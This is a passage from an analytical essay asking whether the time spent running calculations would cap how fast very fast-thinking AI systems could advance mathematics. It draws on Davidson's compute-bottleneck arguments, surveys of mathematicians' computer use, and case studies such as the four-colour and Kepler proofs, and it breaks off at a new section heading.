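So far the AI has followed the same method as the human, with faster thinking and more chips. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) also considers changes in method. It mostly argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments need not stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI, at least early on. Several of its arguments are general enough to try on mathematics.

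Bottlenecks tend to look weaker over longer periods. Economists' estimates of ρ, which Davidson says range from −1.2 to −0.15, mostly describe what happens within a year or so. The Cobb–Douglas function, where ρ = 0, describes long-run economic growth well. Davidson takes an explanation from Chad Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones). A firm that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well with the machines it has, but over time people invent ways of working that suit the new mix. AIs that think very fast might need only days or weeks to make this adjustment.

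Suppose the 100-day project could also be done with 950 days of thinking and only 0.05 days of calculation, a little over an hour. No human would choose this second method, and when thinking is 100 times faster (N = 100), the original method still takes less time, 5.95 days against 9.55. But from about N = 173 the second method is faster, and at N = 1,000 it takes one day instead of 5.1. Each method obeys Amdahl's law, but having both raises the project's maximum speedup from 20 to 2,000. If ten times as much thinking could always cut the calculation by a factor of 100, the speedup would grow without limit, roughly as N^(2/3).

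An AI would have to discover the second method first, and that could be harder than finishing the project. Mathematicians usually can't tell in advance whether a shorter way exists, so the search for one may take longer than the calculation it would save. An AI could reduce this risk by starting the calculation and searching for a shorter way at the same time, which would use some extra chips but add hardly any time.

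These improvements also run out eventually. When only irreducible calculation is left, Amdahl's law applies again, with s counting only that part. If 0.1 of the five days were irreducible, the ceiling would be 1,000, whatever value of ρ had described the earlier savings. A CES function can't represent this shift because its σ is constant.

Davidson similarly objects that estimates of ρ often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of about two, while AI forecasters apply them to ratios thousands of times larger. His best guess for AI research is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He reached it largely by asking how many times faster progress could get with unlimited thinking, and judging a limit below 10, or even 30, implausible. That judgement depends on what researchers can do with AI experiments, such as stopping them early or running smaller ones, so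 it doesn't automatically apply to mathematics. The ceilings of 1,800 and 3.2 million above should be treated with the same caution.

Davidson also points out that if better algorithms make AI models twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. The usual objection is that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, which keep growing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes this objection in its equations by dividing a firm's research computing by the computing it uses to train its main model. It then multiplies the result by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs.

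An unsolved mathematical problem doesn't get bigger when algorithms improve, so a program that runs twice as fast halves the calculation time. But extrapolating from small cases is less reliable in mathematics. In the earlier example, for every n below 10,000, none of the factors that xⁿ − 1 splits into had a larger coefficient than the nth cyclotomic polynomial, but the pattern failed at n = 14,235.

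### Weakest links and strongest links

A CES function with negative ρ describes weakest links, where the slowest part limits the speed of the whole. Jones compares research to a rocket with a thousand parts, which won't fly if the engine is missing. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones as saying that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Davidson replies that there may be several routes to better AI and that only one of them has to work, which he calls a strongest link. Compute would then hold back progress only if it held back every route.

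Proofs have weakest links on the inside. Every step has to be right, and a search through a million cases proves nothing if it leaves out one that matters. But a theorem needs only one proof. If proof i takes tᵢ days of thinking at human speed and cᵢ days of calculation, the time to reach the theorem is

T = the smallest value of tᵢ/N + cᵢ

As N grows, the tᵢ/N terms shrink, and the proof with the least calculation wins. Its running time sets the limit, even if every proof that humans would have chosen needs far more. A long calculation in the first proof of a theorem is therefore weak evidence that AI mathematicians would need a long calculation too. (How often mathematicians have actually found ways to avoid calculation is a matter for the historical record.)

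Davidson's argument is less helpful when people want the output of a calculation, such as the factors of a particular 300-digit number or a table of a million examples. Proving that the factors exist doesn't produce them, and although thinking may find a better algorithm, a machine still has to run it. The same is true of exploration, when a mathematician wants data because nobody knows yet what to prove.

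The strongest-link argument also assumes that the AI finds the good route. Many copies of the AI can try different routes at once. But if the proof with little calculation takes a million days of human thought, an AI that is 100 times faster still needs 10,000 days, and it will do better to run the program. Jones expects AI to speed up fields like pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all the work there is cognition. That expectation holds if some proof has a small cᵢ without an enormous tᵢ.

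### Simulating a calculation by thinking

Davidson also gives an argument, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, that there is no ceiling in principle. The experiments in AI research consist of arithmetic, and unlimited AIs could do this arithmetic in their heads, without other machines. Thinking could then replace calculation completely, and a CES function with negative ρ would be wrong in the limit. Davidson adds that nobody could do this in practice.

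Thinking can in principle replace calculation. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that a language model can carry out any algorithm on any input just by producing text. They started from 1,857 simple rules that together can imitate any computer. Each rule matches two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two symbols at the end. They then found a prompt that made Llama 4, an open model from Meta, apply every rule correctly. By applying the rules repeatedly to its own growing text, the model can run any program.

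Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a large scale in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1 percent of its moves wrong will typically fail after about a hundred moves.

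Meyerson and colleagues therefore used a separate call to a small language model for each move and gave it the strategy to follow. They kept asking for answers to each move until one answer was three votes ahead. The system made every move correctly, but it took more than three million calls to solve a puzzle that, as they acknowledge, a short program can solve.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) explains why a model needs so many tokens (the words and parts of words it produces) to calculate by reasoning. A program that checks ten million numbers is a few dozen tokens long, and it would be no longer for ten billion. A model that does the checking by reasoning has to write out every check, so its text grows with the number of cases. Writing out in full the standard method for solving 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns would mean describing on the order of a billion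 operations.

An AI could not feasibly replace the five days of calculation in the 100-day project by writing out the steps itself. A processor core that does a billion simple steps a second does about 430 trillion in five days. At one step per token and 100 tokens a second, an AI would need about 137,000 years to write them out. Even if it were 100 times faster, it would need about 1,370 years.

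Running more copies of the model doesn't solve the problem, even when the calculation is parallel, because every copy needs chips. The Llama model in the proof uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes roughly 34 billion arithmetic operations. Imitating a single operation would therefore take billions of operations, on chips that could have run the program directly. Thinking saves calculation when it finds a way to skip steps, but writing out every step makes the job longer.

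*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes work at the company Percepta on running ordinary programs inside a language model, for millions of steps in a few seconds and without an outside tool. This is far faster than reasoning through the steps in words, though an ordinary processor does billions of steps in the same time. It doesn't replace calculation with thinking, because the model is still running a program that the mathematics requires.

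## What surveys show about mathematicians' use of computers

The 5 percent calculation share in the 100-day project was an invented figure. Replacing it with a real one would require measuring how much of a project's time goes to running programs. The existing surveys, interviews and citation counts cover only how many mathematicians use computers and what they use them for.

### The Canadian survey

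In spring 2009, Buteau, Jarvis and Lavicza surveyed mathematicians across Canada. Of the 302 who took part, 43 percent said they used programming in their research and 18 percent in their teaching, according to Broley, Caron and Saint-Aubin (2017) in *Levels of Programming in Mathematical Research and University Mathematics Education*.

The survey had 32 questions, in English and French, and was mainly about teaching with computer algebra systems, programs that manipulate formulas as well as numbers. Nipissing University's *Canadian Survey* estimates that about 2,300 mathematicians worked at Canadian universities and Quebec's colleges, so roughly 13 percent of them answered. People who like computers were probably more willing to answer. If none of the other 2,000 or so mathematicians programmed, the rate among all 2,300 would be 6 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 93 percent.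 Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't rule out a rate well below 43 percent.

The survey's definition of programming, on the other hand, probably lowered the figure. Buteau and colleagues counted languages such as Fortran, Java and C++ as programming, but put Maple, R and MATLAB in separate categories. A mathematician who regularly ran MATLAB scripts might therefore not be among the 43 percent. Broley and colleagues later interviewed 14 Canadian mathematicians and found that they disagreed about what counts as programming. The examples ranged from finding an integral with Mathematica to writing a thousand-line program in C.

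The survey is also 17 years old. AI systems can now write the code, so more mathematicians probably use programs today. Buteau and colleagues asked how people used technology in their teaching, but not how they used it in their research. Lavicza did the same in an earlier survey of 1,103 mathematicians in the United States, Britain and Hungary.

### Pure and applied mathematicians

Interviews give a better idea of what the computers are for. In September and October 2023, Jan-Fredrik Olsen talked to 15 mathematicians at one university, for between an hour and a half and two hours each. Olsen, Odden and Lockwood (2026), in *Diverse yet consistent*, sorted them into three groups:

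| Group | People | Place of computing in their research |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 6 | Outside the research itself, though often useful for checking examples and conjectures |
| Numerical | 3 | Part of the subject, because they study algorithms, but less important to them than theory |
| Applied | 6 | Necessary for solving real-world problems |

One pure mathematician called the computer a tremendous help, "but it is only a help". At the other extreme, an interviewee said that without computers and programming, "I would not have managed to accomplish anything". An applied mathematician who develops and deploys solutions to practical problems considered mathematics and computing equally important tools.

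The numerical mathematicians were harder to classify. One said that programming was not the most important part of the work, but would be suspicious of a paper that presented a numerical method without graphs of its performance, because the authors might be hiding that the method didn't work.

There was also an exception among the pure mathematicians. He used Macaulay, an algebra program, to find equations for geometric objects that nobody could work out with pen and paper, and he relied on the results in his theoretical arguments. He still thought his theorems should make sense without computers, and felt that part of the explanation was missing. He needed the calculations, even though he saw them as outside the purpose of his research.

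Broley and colleagues found a similar division in Canada. A pure mathematician described programming as useful but not necessary, while an applied one called it "absolutely indispensable". Applied mathematicians often study models that have no exact solution, so they have to simulate them and rerun the simulations with different parameters to compare scenarios. In pure mathematics, the same person might program a lot for one project and not at all for the next.

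The labels depend on who assigns them and why. In *How Disciplinary Norms Influence Mathematicians' Views of Programming in Undergraduate Mathematics*, Olsen and Odden (2026) divided the same 15 people into four groups: five "classical pure", three "computational pure", two "classical applied" and five "computational applied". An average for pure mathematics would hide the difference between the two pure groups. Almost all of the classical pure mathematicians had tried numerical exploration, but only one did it regularly, with snippets so short that he hesitated to call them programming. The computational pure mathematicians were skilled programmers who could use a supercomputer if they needed one.

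These interviews can't show how common computer use is among mathematicians in general. Olsen and his colleagues deliberately looked for people with different habits, and they chose the University of Oslo because it had included computing in its science degrees for more than 20 years. They also relied on what people said about their work rather than observing it.

But the interviews suggest one reason to be careful with a low calculation share in pure mathematics. According to Olsen and Odden, classical mathematicians tend to change problems when their theoretical tools don't work, while computational mathematicians are prepared to extend the tools. If people avoid problems that need long calculations, their past projects will contain little calculation. An AI that had to work through a fixed list of open problems could face much more.

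Differences in s between fields could matter a great deal. If s were, hypothetically, 0.1 percent in a pure field and 10 percent in an applied one, AI that thinks 100 times faster would speed up the pure field about ten times as much as the applied field. The interviews suggest that s is larger in applied fields, but they don't show how much larger.

### Software in published papers

Citations offer a second measure, which doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. The index swMATH lists mathematical software and the publications that refer to it. It finds these publications in zbMATH, a bibliographic database of mathematics, by matching the names of known programs against titles, keywords and reference lists. At the end of September 2021, it had found references to software in 244,084 of about 4.3 million entries, or 5.7 percent, according to Chrapary, Dalitz and colleagues in *swMATH*.

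The figures in Sperber (2016) for January 2016 work out at about 3 percent. The percentage nearly doubled over the next six years, but part of the increase probably came from recognising more software in older papers, because the index grew from 11,700 programs to almost 40,000. The database also includes papers from before computers existed, which lowers both percentages.

The 5.7 percent and the Canadian 43 percent can both be right, even if every paper cites its software properly, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of people. A mathematician who programmed for one paper out of 20 could answer yes to the survey but would add only one paper to the index.

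Many mathematicians don't cite the software they use. Katz and Chue Hong (2018), in *Software Citation in Theory and Practice*, describe software citation as neither standardised nor widely practised. Even a well-known program can be hard to trace. According to the EMS Newsletter (2019), mathematicians who use Singular, a computer algebra system, may cite its website, its manual or a related book. A short program they write themselves may have no name for an index to match.

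Mathematicians often leave exploratory calculations out of their papers. Viviane Pons, who works in combinatorics, has written code for all her papers. In *Combinatorics of the Permutahedra, Associahedra, and Friends*, Pons (2023) explains that such experiments belong to the early stages of research and can be absent from the final result. One pure mathematician whom Broley and colleagues interviewed writes programs to test conjectures, because "you'd better know it's true beyond a doubt" before trying to prove something. Once he has the proof, he sees no need to discuss the programs.

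Counting software mentions can also overstate use. *Links between mathematical software (swMATH) and publications (zbMATH Open)* (2024) labels each link as either a mention or the creation of a program, and a paper can mention a program that its authors never ran. But unreported use is probably the bigger problem.

Researchers in other fields report more dependence on software. Katz and Chue Hong cite surveys in which 67 percent of academics at leading British universities and 63 percent of American postdoctoral researchers said their work would be impossible without it. Only 10 percent and 6 percent, respectively, said that not having it would make no difference. A separate check found that 32 of 40 research articles in *Nature* (80 percent) mentioned software. That figure can't fairly be compared with the 5.7 percent for mathematics, because it came from people reading recent articles,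 while the mathematics figure came from matching names in a database that goes back generations. Katz and Chue Hong wrote that a similar survey of mathematicians would be welcome.

### From rate of use to time

The survey doesn't distinguish a mathematician who runs one ten-second program a year from one who keeps a cluster busy for months, so both could be among the 43 percent. Asking whether computers are indispensable doesn't help much in estimating computing time either, since an essential calculation can take just a second. Olsen and his colleagues don't say how long the Macaulay calculations ran.

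A simple formula shows how little the rate of use tells us about s. Let u be the share of mathematicians who use programs and w the average share of those users' project time that goes to calculation, including the projects for which they write no code. If everyone's projects take equally long and the other mathematicians do no calculation, then

Average s = u × w

With u = 43 percent, the result can be almost anything up to 43 percent:

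| Users' calculation share (w) | Average s | Ceiling (1/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (an hour in 100 days) | 0.02% | About 5,600 |
| 1% | 0.43% | 233 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 23 |
| 50% | 21.5% | 4.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 2.3 |

The last row is unrealistic, because nobody does research without thinking, but the limits in the other rows still range from negligible to severe. The true average could also be higher than the formula gives, because some people outside the 43 percent used Maple or MATLAB.

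These ceilings apply only to someone who does all the projects one after another. If w is 10 percent, the ceiling on users' own work would be 10, not 23.

Pons's work shows how a mathematician could use computers often and still have a very small s. In one project she was looking for a way to order a family of 23 objects so that exactly 161 pairs were comparable. She tried possible orderings by hand and used a program to check them. According to a note in another program, she had tested a conjecture for sizes 3 to 12. She also compared her hand calculations with the program's output to check that she had understood the definitions. This comparison exposed a misprint in one draft, where "<" should have been "≤".

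She gives no running times, but checks of this size look quick. Most of the work she describes is thinking, which includes writing the code. She would count as a heavy user in any survey, yet her calculation share could be well below 1 percent. The share would be higher for someone who needed much larger cases, since the number of objects in problems like these usually grows very fast with their size.

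### How to measure the share directly

Measuring s would take a time-use study that followed projects from beginning to end. Researchers could recruit mathematicians as they started new projects and, with their permission, install software to record when each program began and ended and how many processors it used. They would also message the mathematicians' phones at random moments during the day to ask whether they were thinking, writing code, waiting for a result or doing something else. This would be more reliable than asking them months later. Olsen and Odden say that mathematicians may misdescribe their own work without realising it, which is a known difficulty of this kind of research.

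The study would also need to record which runs held up later work. Suppose a mathematician starts a ten-hour run on 20 evenings of a 100-day project and reads the results each morning. The mathematician never waits for the machine, but the runs take 200 of the project's 2,400 hours, or 8.3 percent. If each run depended on the result of the one before, even a much faster AI would have to wait for all of them, and the project could go at most 12 times faster. If the runs were independent, the AI could do them all at once on 20 machines and wait only ten hours.

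For each run, the mathematician would note what they had to know before starting it and what they couldn't do until it finished. They should also record failed runs separately from final ones, because an AI that makes fewer programming mistakes would avoid some of the failures.

A study of published papers would leave out projects that people abandoned because the calculation was too long, which are the projects where calculation limits research most. Following projects from the start would be harder but would include some of these. It would still leave out problems that nobody attempted because they expected the calculation to be too long.

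The sample would have to be fairly large, because a few projects may account for most of the calculation. If one project in 20 were calculation-heavy, a random sample of 15 would have a 46 percent chance of containing none. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 calculation-heavy projects, still not many to divide between number theory, combinatorics and fluid dynamics. Researchers could choose more projects from fields where calculation is common and then adjust the averages to correct for this. The citation index would help identify those fields, because it breaks down the papers that use each program by subject, as Azzouz-Thuderoz, Schubotz and Teschke describe in *Sustaining the swMATH project*.

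The results should include how much of the calculation was serial and the whole distribution of s in each field, since an average can hide a few calculation-heavy projects.

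## How much time calculation took in computer-assisted research

A few well-known computer-assisted projects have records of how long the machines ran and when the work began and ended. Dividing the machine time by the length of the project gives the calculation share s. The results are rough because mathematicians usually report processor-hours rather than elapsed time, and few write down the day they started.

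### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken's proof uses configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, if necessary after swapping some colours. The smallest map that needed five colours therefore could not contain a reducible configuration. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find an unavoidable set, which is a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one, and show that every configuration in it is reducible.

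The computer's main job was testing reducibility. For each configuration, it went through the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of countries. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14 has 199,291. Each extra country in the ring made the test take about four times as long (Wilson 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

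People did most of the work of finding the unavoidable set. Their method, discharging, gives a country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. On the maps that matter for the proof, the charges add up to 12. The mathematician then chooses rules for moving charge between countries. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and the possible surroundings of such countries give the unavoidable set. When Appel and Haken could not show that a configuration in the set was reducible, they adjusted the rules.

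Appel and Haken began their work on the four colour theorem in late 1972. The first computer runs took only a few hours, and they changed the rules or the program about every two weeks. They then spent more than a year proving that the method would produce a suitable set of configurations. In the first half of 1976 they worked out the final 487 rules by hand and examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations. They finished in late June.

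The University of Illinois gave Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken about 1,200 hours of computer time for their proof of the four color theorem. On one machine, that is 50 days, or 3.8 percent of a project that lasted roughly 1,300 days. They used more than one computer, so the elapsed time may have been shorter. But most of the heavy computing came near the end. If all of it fell in the first half of 1976, calculation took up as much as 27 percent of those six months.

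They were also lucky that the university's administrators bought a powerful new computer in March 1976, and that Appel was almost its only user for a while. The team estimated that the computer saved two years of reducibility testing. If they had instead spent those two years waiting for results, s would have been nearly 40 percent.

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues published a simpler proof of the four color theorem in 1997 because mathematicians had not fully accepted the first one. The new proof still needed a computer, but its unavoidable set has 633 configurations instead of 1,476, according to *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009). That paper gives another proof, with 2,822 configurations, which takes more computer time because it uses only the simpler of two kinds of reducibility.

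*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a fourth proof, which uses more than 8,000 configurations. A computer with 256 cores can run all the checks within a couple of hours, a negligible part of any research project. But the team also ran the same code many times while searching for the right set of configurations. Checking a finished proof can therefore take much less computing time than finding it.

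### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They reduced the problem to one ball and its immediate neighbours, and showed that any counterexample would correspond to a graph with special properties. Computers then listed all such graphs and ruled them out one by one. The computers also proved a large number of inequalities with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers so that rounding errors cannot make the result wrong.

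*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) reports that these calculations took about 2,000 hours on Sparc workstations. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that he put all his efforts into the proof from January 1994 until the announcement in August 1998, about 1,670 days. On a single workstation, 2,000 hours is 83 days, so s is at most about 5 percent for the final calculations. Running several workstations at once would make s smaller, while counting failed and preliminary runs would make it larger.

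The twelve referees took longer than the machines. They worked for years before giving up from exhaustion, and the full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. If we count the project as ending at publication, s falls to about 1.8 percent.

Hales was frustrated by the delay, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof that a computer could check. Flyspeck took an estimated 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of proof code. Checking the inequalities was again the longest calculation. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that it needed about 5,000 processor-hours in July and August 2014. On 32 cores, that took less than a week. Two other calculations took less than a day each, and the main part of the proof took about five hours. In total, the calculations took about nine of the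 project's 4,230 days, so s is 0.2 percent.

Hales spent months reworking the inequalities so that an ordinary program could check them in about 10 hours. The formal version took about 500 times as much processor time because the proof assistant had to derive every arithmetic operation as a theorem. It would have taken far longer if Alexey Solovyev had not built large addition and multiplication tables inside the system and worked out in advance how many digits each step needed.

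The Flyspeck team accepted more calculation to save human effort. As Hales revised the proof for the project, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 he switched to a way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had just introduced, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. The number of intermediate graphs the computer had to generate rose from about 20 million to 2 billion, but the program still finished in a few hours once the team had optimised it.

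The amount of calculation in this proof was therefore partly a choice. Hales had little time himself but plenty of computer time, so he moved work to the computer. An AI that thinks very fast might prefer the 1,000-page proof instead.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that they can't in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

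They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. They gave each number a variable for its group, and each triple a condition that its members must not all be in the same group. There were too many divisions to try them all, so one program split the problem into a million smaller ones by fixing the groups of some well-chosen numbers, and then split each of those again. A second program showed that every case led to a contradiction.

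Solving the problem took about 35,000 processor-hours, or about two days on 800 cores. Checking the proof took 16,000 more processor-hours, which would be 20 hours on the same cores. The total machine time on 800 cores would therefore be about 2.7 days.

Heule and colleagues do not report how long the project took. They consulted some of their references in November 2015 and the paper came out in May 2016, so six months is a reasonable guess. That makes s about 1.5 percent. If the project took three months, s would be 3 percent, and if it took a year, 0.7 percent.

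Other researchers later checked the result with a program that had been formally proved correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that rebuilding the proof took 508 processor-days, converting it to a new format took 871, and verifying it took 2,608. The total is about 96,000 processor-hours, nearly three times as much as finding the proof took. On 800 cores it would take five days. If mathematicians had required this kind of check from the start, s would have been about 3.7 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

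### An experiment in Schubert calculus

The fourth project explored a conjecture in Schubert calculus without proving it. Schubert calculus counts the lines, planes and higher-dimensional flat spaces that meet given ones in specified ways. For example, there are normally two lines that meet four given lines in space, although the solutions may involve complex numbers. According to the Secant Conjecture, all the solutions are real if each given space passes through points on its own separate stretch of a certain curve.

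To test one instance, a program picked points on the curve, wrote down the equations, eliminated all but one of the unknowns and counted the real solutions of the remaining equation. Hillar, García-Puente and colleagues (2009), in *Experimentation at the Frontiers of Reality in Schubert Calculus*, ran the program mainly on 191 computers in teaching labs at Texas A&M University, when students weren't using them. The computers had more than 500 cores in total.

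The team stopped the experiment on 26 May 2010, after computing about 2.06 billion instances of 703 problems. García-Puente, Hein and colleagues (2010) report in *The Secant Conjecture in the real Schubert calculus* that about a quarter of the instances tested the conjecture directly, and that it held in every one. The team used the rest to explore what happens when the stretches of curve overlap. *Experimentation in the Schubert Calculus* (2013) reports that the experiment used 1.07 terahertz-years of computing, which would take a one-gigahertz processor 1,070 years. If the cores ran at about two gigahertz, this is 4.7 million processor-hours.

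The team chose its software in autumn 2007. *Frontiers of Reality in Schubert Calculus* (2009) reports that the experiment had been running for nine months by July 2009, so it must have started in about October 2008. It ran for about 19 months of the three years between the choice of software and the results paper of October 2010, which gives an s of about 53 percent.

However, the mathematics did not require the experiment to run for 19 months. The team had planned to stop in December 2009, and a month of data would have been strong evidence. An earlier experiment on a related conjecture used 15.76 gigahertz-years, about a seventieth as much, and the next experiment had reached 1,894 gigahertz-years by August 2013. The experiments grew with the available computing power, as Gustafson would have expected.

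### The shares compared

In the table, "est." marks a figure reconstructed from dates, processor-hours or an assumption. All the shares and ceilings are estimates too.

| Project | Processor-hours | Elapsed machine time | Length of project | Calculation share (s) | Ceiling (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 1,200 | Up to 50 days (est.) | 1,300 days (est.) | 3.8% | 26 |
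| Kepler conjecture, 1998 proof | 2,000 | Up to 83 days (est.) | 1,670 days | 5% | 20 |
| Kepler conjecture, Flyspeck | 5,050 (est.) | 9 days (est.) | 4,230 days | 0.2% | About 500 |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 51,000 | 2.7 days (est.) | 180 days (est.) | 1.5% | 67 |
| Schubert calculus experiment | 4.7 million (est.) | 19 months (est.) | 36 months (est.) | 53% | 1.9 |

The ceilings assume the same calculations on the same machines, and they hold even if the calculations ran in the background.

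The figures are not fully comparable. The 1,200 hours for the four-colour theorem seem to be all the computer time the university provided, including unsuccessful runs, but the 2,000 hours for the Kepler conjecture are the running time of the finished calculations. The starting dates are also debatable. Hales was already trying ways to divide up space in 1989, and counting from then would roughly halve s for his 1998 proof. Appel and Haken built on the work of Heinrich Heesch, who had been studying the four-colour problem since the 1930s.

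### The effect of parallel machines

The Pythagorean triples problem took about 25 times as many processor-hours as the 1998 Kepler proof, but its calculation share, s, is smaller because the work ran on 800 cores. On a single core it would have taken 5.8 years, and s would have been about 92 percent. Flyspeck's calculations would have taken about 210 days on one core, raising s from 0.2 to 5 percent, and the Schubert experiment would have taken more than 500 years.

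All three calculations split up easily. Splitting the triples problem into a million parts took about 1,000 seconds on one core. Each part then took an average of about two minutes to solve and one minute to check, and no part had to wait for another. With a million cores, most of the work could have been finished in about 20 minutes, though the hardest parts would have taken longer.

In the Schubert experiment, the team knew of no satisfactory way to share one elimination among several processors, so each core worked on different instances. The slowest instances took more than 40,000 gigahertz-seconds, or at least five and a half hours on a two-gigahertz core. With enough machines, the whole experiment might therefore have taken less than a day instead of 19 months. Its ceiling of 1.9 mostly reflects how much computing power was available in the teaching labs at Texas A&M.

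Nearly all the calculation in these three projects belongs to p, the parallel share, rather than q, the serial share, so AI mathematicians with plenty of hardware could do it much faster. In the four-colour project, each run might be short, but Appel and Haken had to see its output before they could decide how to change the rules for the next one. More machines would not have removed the need to do these runs in sequence.

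### What people spent their time on

In every project but the Schubert experiment, calculation took 5 percent of the time or less. Most of the rest went to designing the proof, writing programs and checking.

Appel and Haken said they spent nine-tenths of their time on unavoidable sets and one-tenth on reducible configurations, while their competitors did the opposite. They thought this was why they won. Haken explained that one should always improve the weakest point. Reducibility was already well developed, so more effort there would have gained little.

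Much of the research on the Kepler conjecture between 1995 and 1998 went into finding faster ways to prove inequalities. Hales and Ferguson wrote separate versions of the code, in C and C++, and compared the results to find bugs. Flyspeck took 20 work-years, or about 36,000 hours at 1,800 hours per work-year, while the final calculations took about 5,000 processor-hours. During the project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof.

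Much of this human work was needed only because the proofs used computers. Counting it as computing would make computing's share of these projects much larger than s. But the work counts as thinking, so a fast AI would speed it up.

People also spent time on making that running time shorter. When Heule and his colleagues first tried the triples problem with standard settings, they estimated that it would take 300,000 processor-hours. Heule then adjusted the rules for splitting it into cases, which brought the total down to 35,000. On 800 cores, this saved about two weeks. In the Schubert experiment, choosing two of the given spaces in a special way reduced one problem from 12 unknowns to four, and each instance then took about a two-hundredth of the computing. (The new instances tested a slightly more general version of the conjecture.)

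Such savings take human effort, so mathematicians tend to stop optimising once the program is fast enough. Hales lists several ways to speed up the Flyspeck calculations further, including a technique from the 1998 proof that the team dropped "for no good reason". A week of computing was short enough for a team that had worked on the proof for 11 years. An AI that expected to finish the rest of the work in a few weeks would have a reason to make these improvements. The measured shares therefore probably include much avoidable calculation.

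### When thinking becomes faster

As in the 100-day project, calculation's small share of the time grows when thinking speeds up. If thinking had been 100 times faster, the 1998 Kepler project would have taken 99 days instead of 1,670, and calculation would have taken up 84 percent of those 99 days. The same speedup would have raised calculation's share to 80 percent in the four-colour project and 60 percent in the Pythagorean triples project.

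Flyspeck would still have taken 42 days of thinking and only nine of calculation. If the thinking had been 1,000 times faster, it would have taken four days, and calculation would have been the larger part of Flyspeck too.

In the early stage of the four-colour project, Appel and Haken worked in cycles of about two weeks, in which they ran the program for a few hours, studied the output and made changes. Waiting for the computer took about 1 percent of each cycle. If they had thought 100 times faster, their two weeks of work would have taken about three and a half hours, and the computer would have accounted for roughly half of each cycle. Thinking even faster could then have at most doubled the pace.

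An AI would have much faster computers than those used in 1976, though. A single modern machine can check all the configurations in the 2026 proof in a couple of hours, even though there are more than five times as many as in the 1976 proof. The old projects are a better guide to how mathematicians divide their time when they work near the limits of their hardware than to how long the same calculations would take now.

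### Projects that left no record

These projects are not a fair sample, because they are all famous and successful. In one respect they make calculation look too important, since people remember them for how much the computer did, and most mathematical papers involve far less calculation or none.

In another respect, these cases understate the importance of calculation, because they leave out projects that people abandoned or never started. The proof of the four-colour theorem was nearly one of those. In the 1960s Heesch and Karl Dürre estimated that their approach might take 50,000 hours of computer time, which no computer of the day could realistically provide. In 1970 Heesch had a list of about 8,900 configurations, some with rings of 18 countries. Appel and Haken later estimated that a thousand configurations with rings that large could take over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

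Computer experts told Haken that his ideas could not be programmed, and he announced in a lecture, "But right now I'm quitting." Appel was in the audience and offered to help. They found better discharging rules that needed no ring larger than 14, which cut the calculation to 1,200 hours. If they had needed the full 100,000 hours on one machine, s would have been about 77 percent and the ceiling would have been 1.3. But they would almost certainly have dropped the problem, so it would not be in the table.

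The Schubert team did record what it left out. One family contained 7,286 problems, and Hillar and colleagues estimated that their software could handle about 3,000 of them. The others would have taken too long or were infeasible. An average over the problems they studied therefore leaves out the other 4,000 or so.

A computer search for finite projective planes can become too long to carry out from one open case to the next. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. Each line contains n + 1 points, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Clement Lam ruled out order 10 in 1989, after about 2,000 hours of calculation on a Cray-1A supercomputer, spread over several years. Hales wrote in his 2013 survey that order 12, the next open case, was still far beyond the reach of computers. Nobody carried out the project because, with the methods known then, calculation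 would have taken up nearly all of its time.

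## How far better ideas have reduced the calculation needed

Better methods could lower the calculation shares measured so far, sometimes by far more than faster computers could.

### The ternary Goldbach problem

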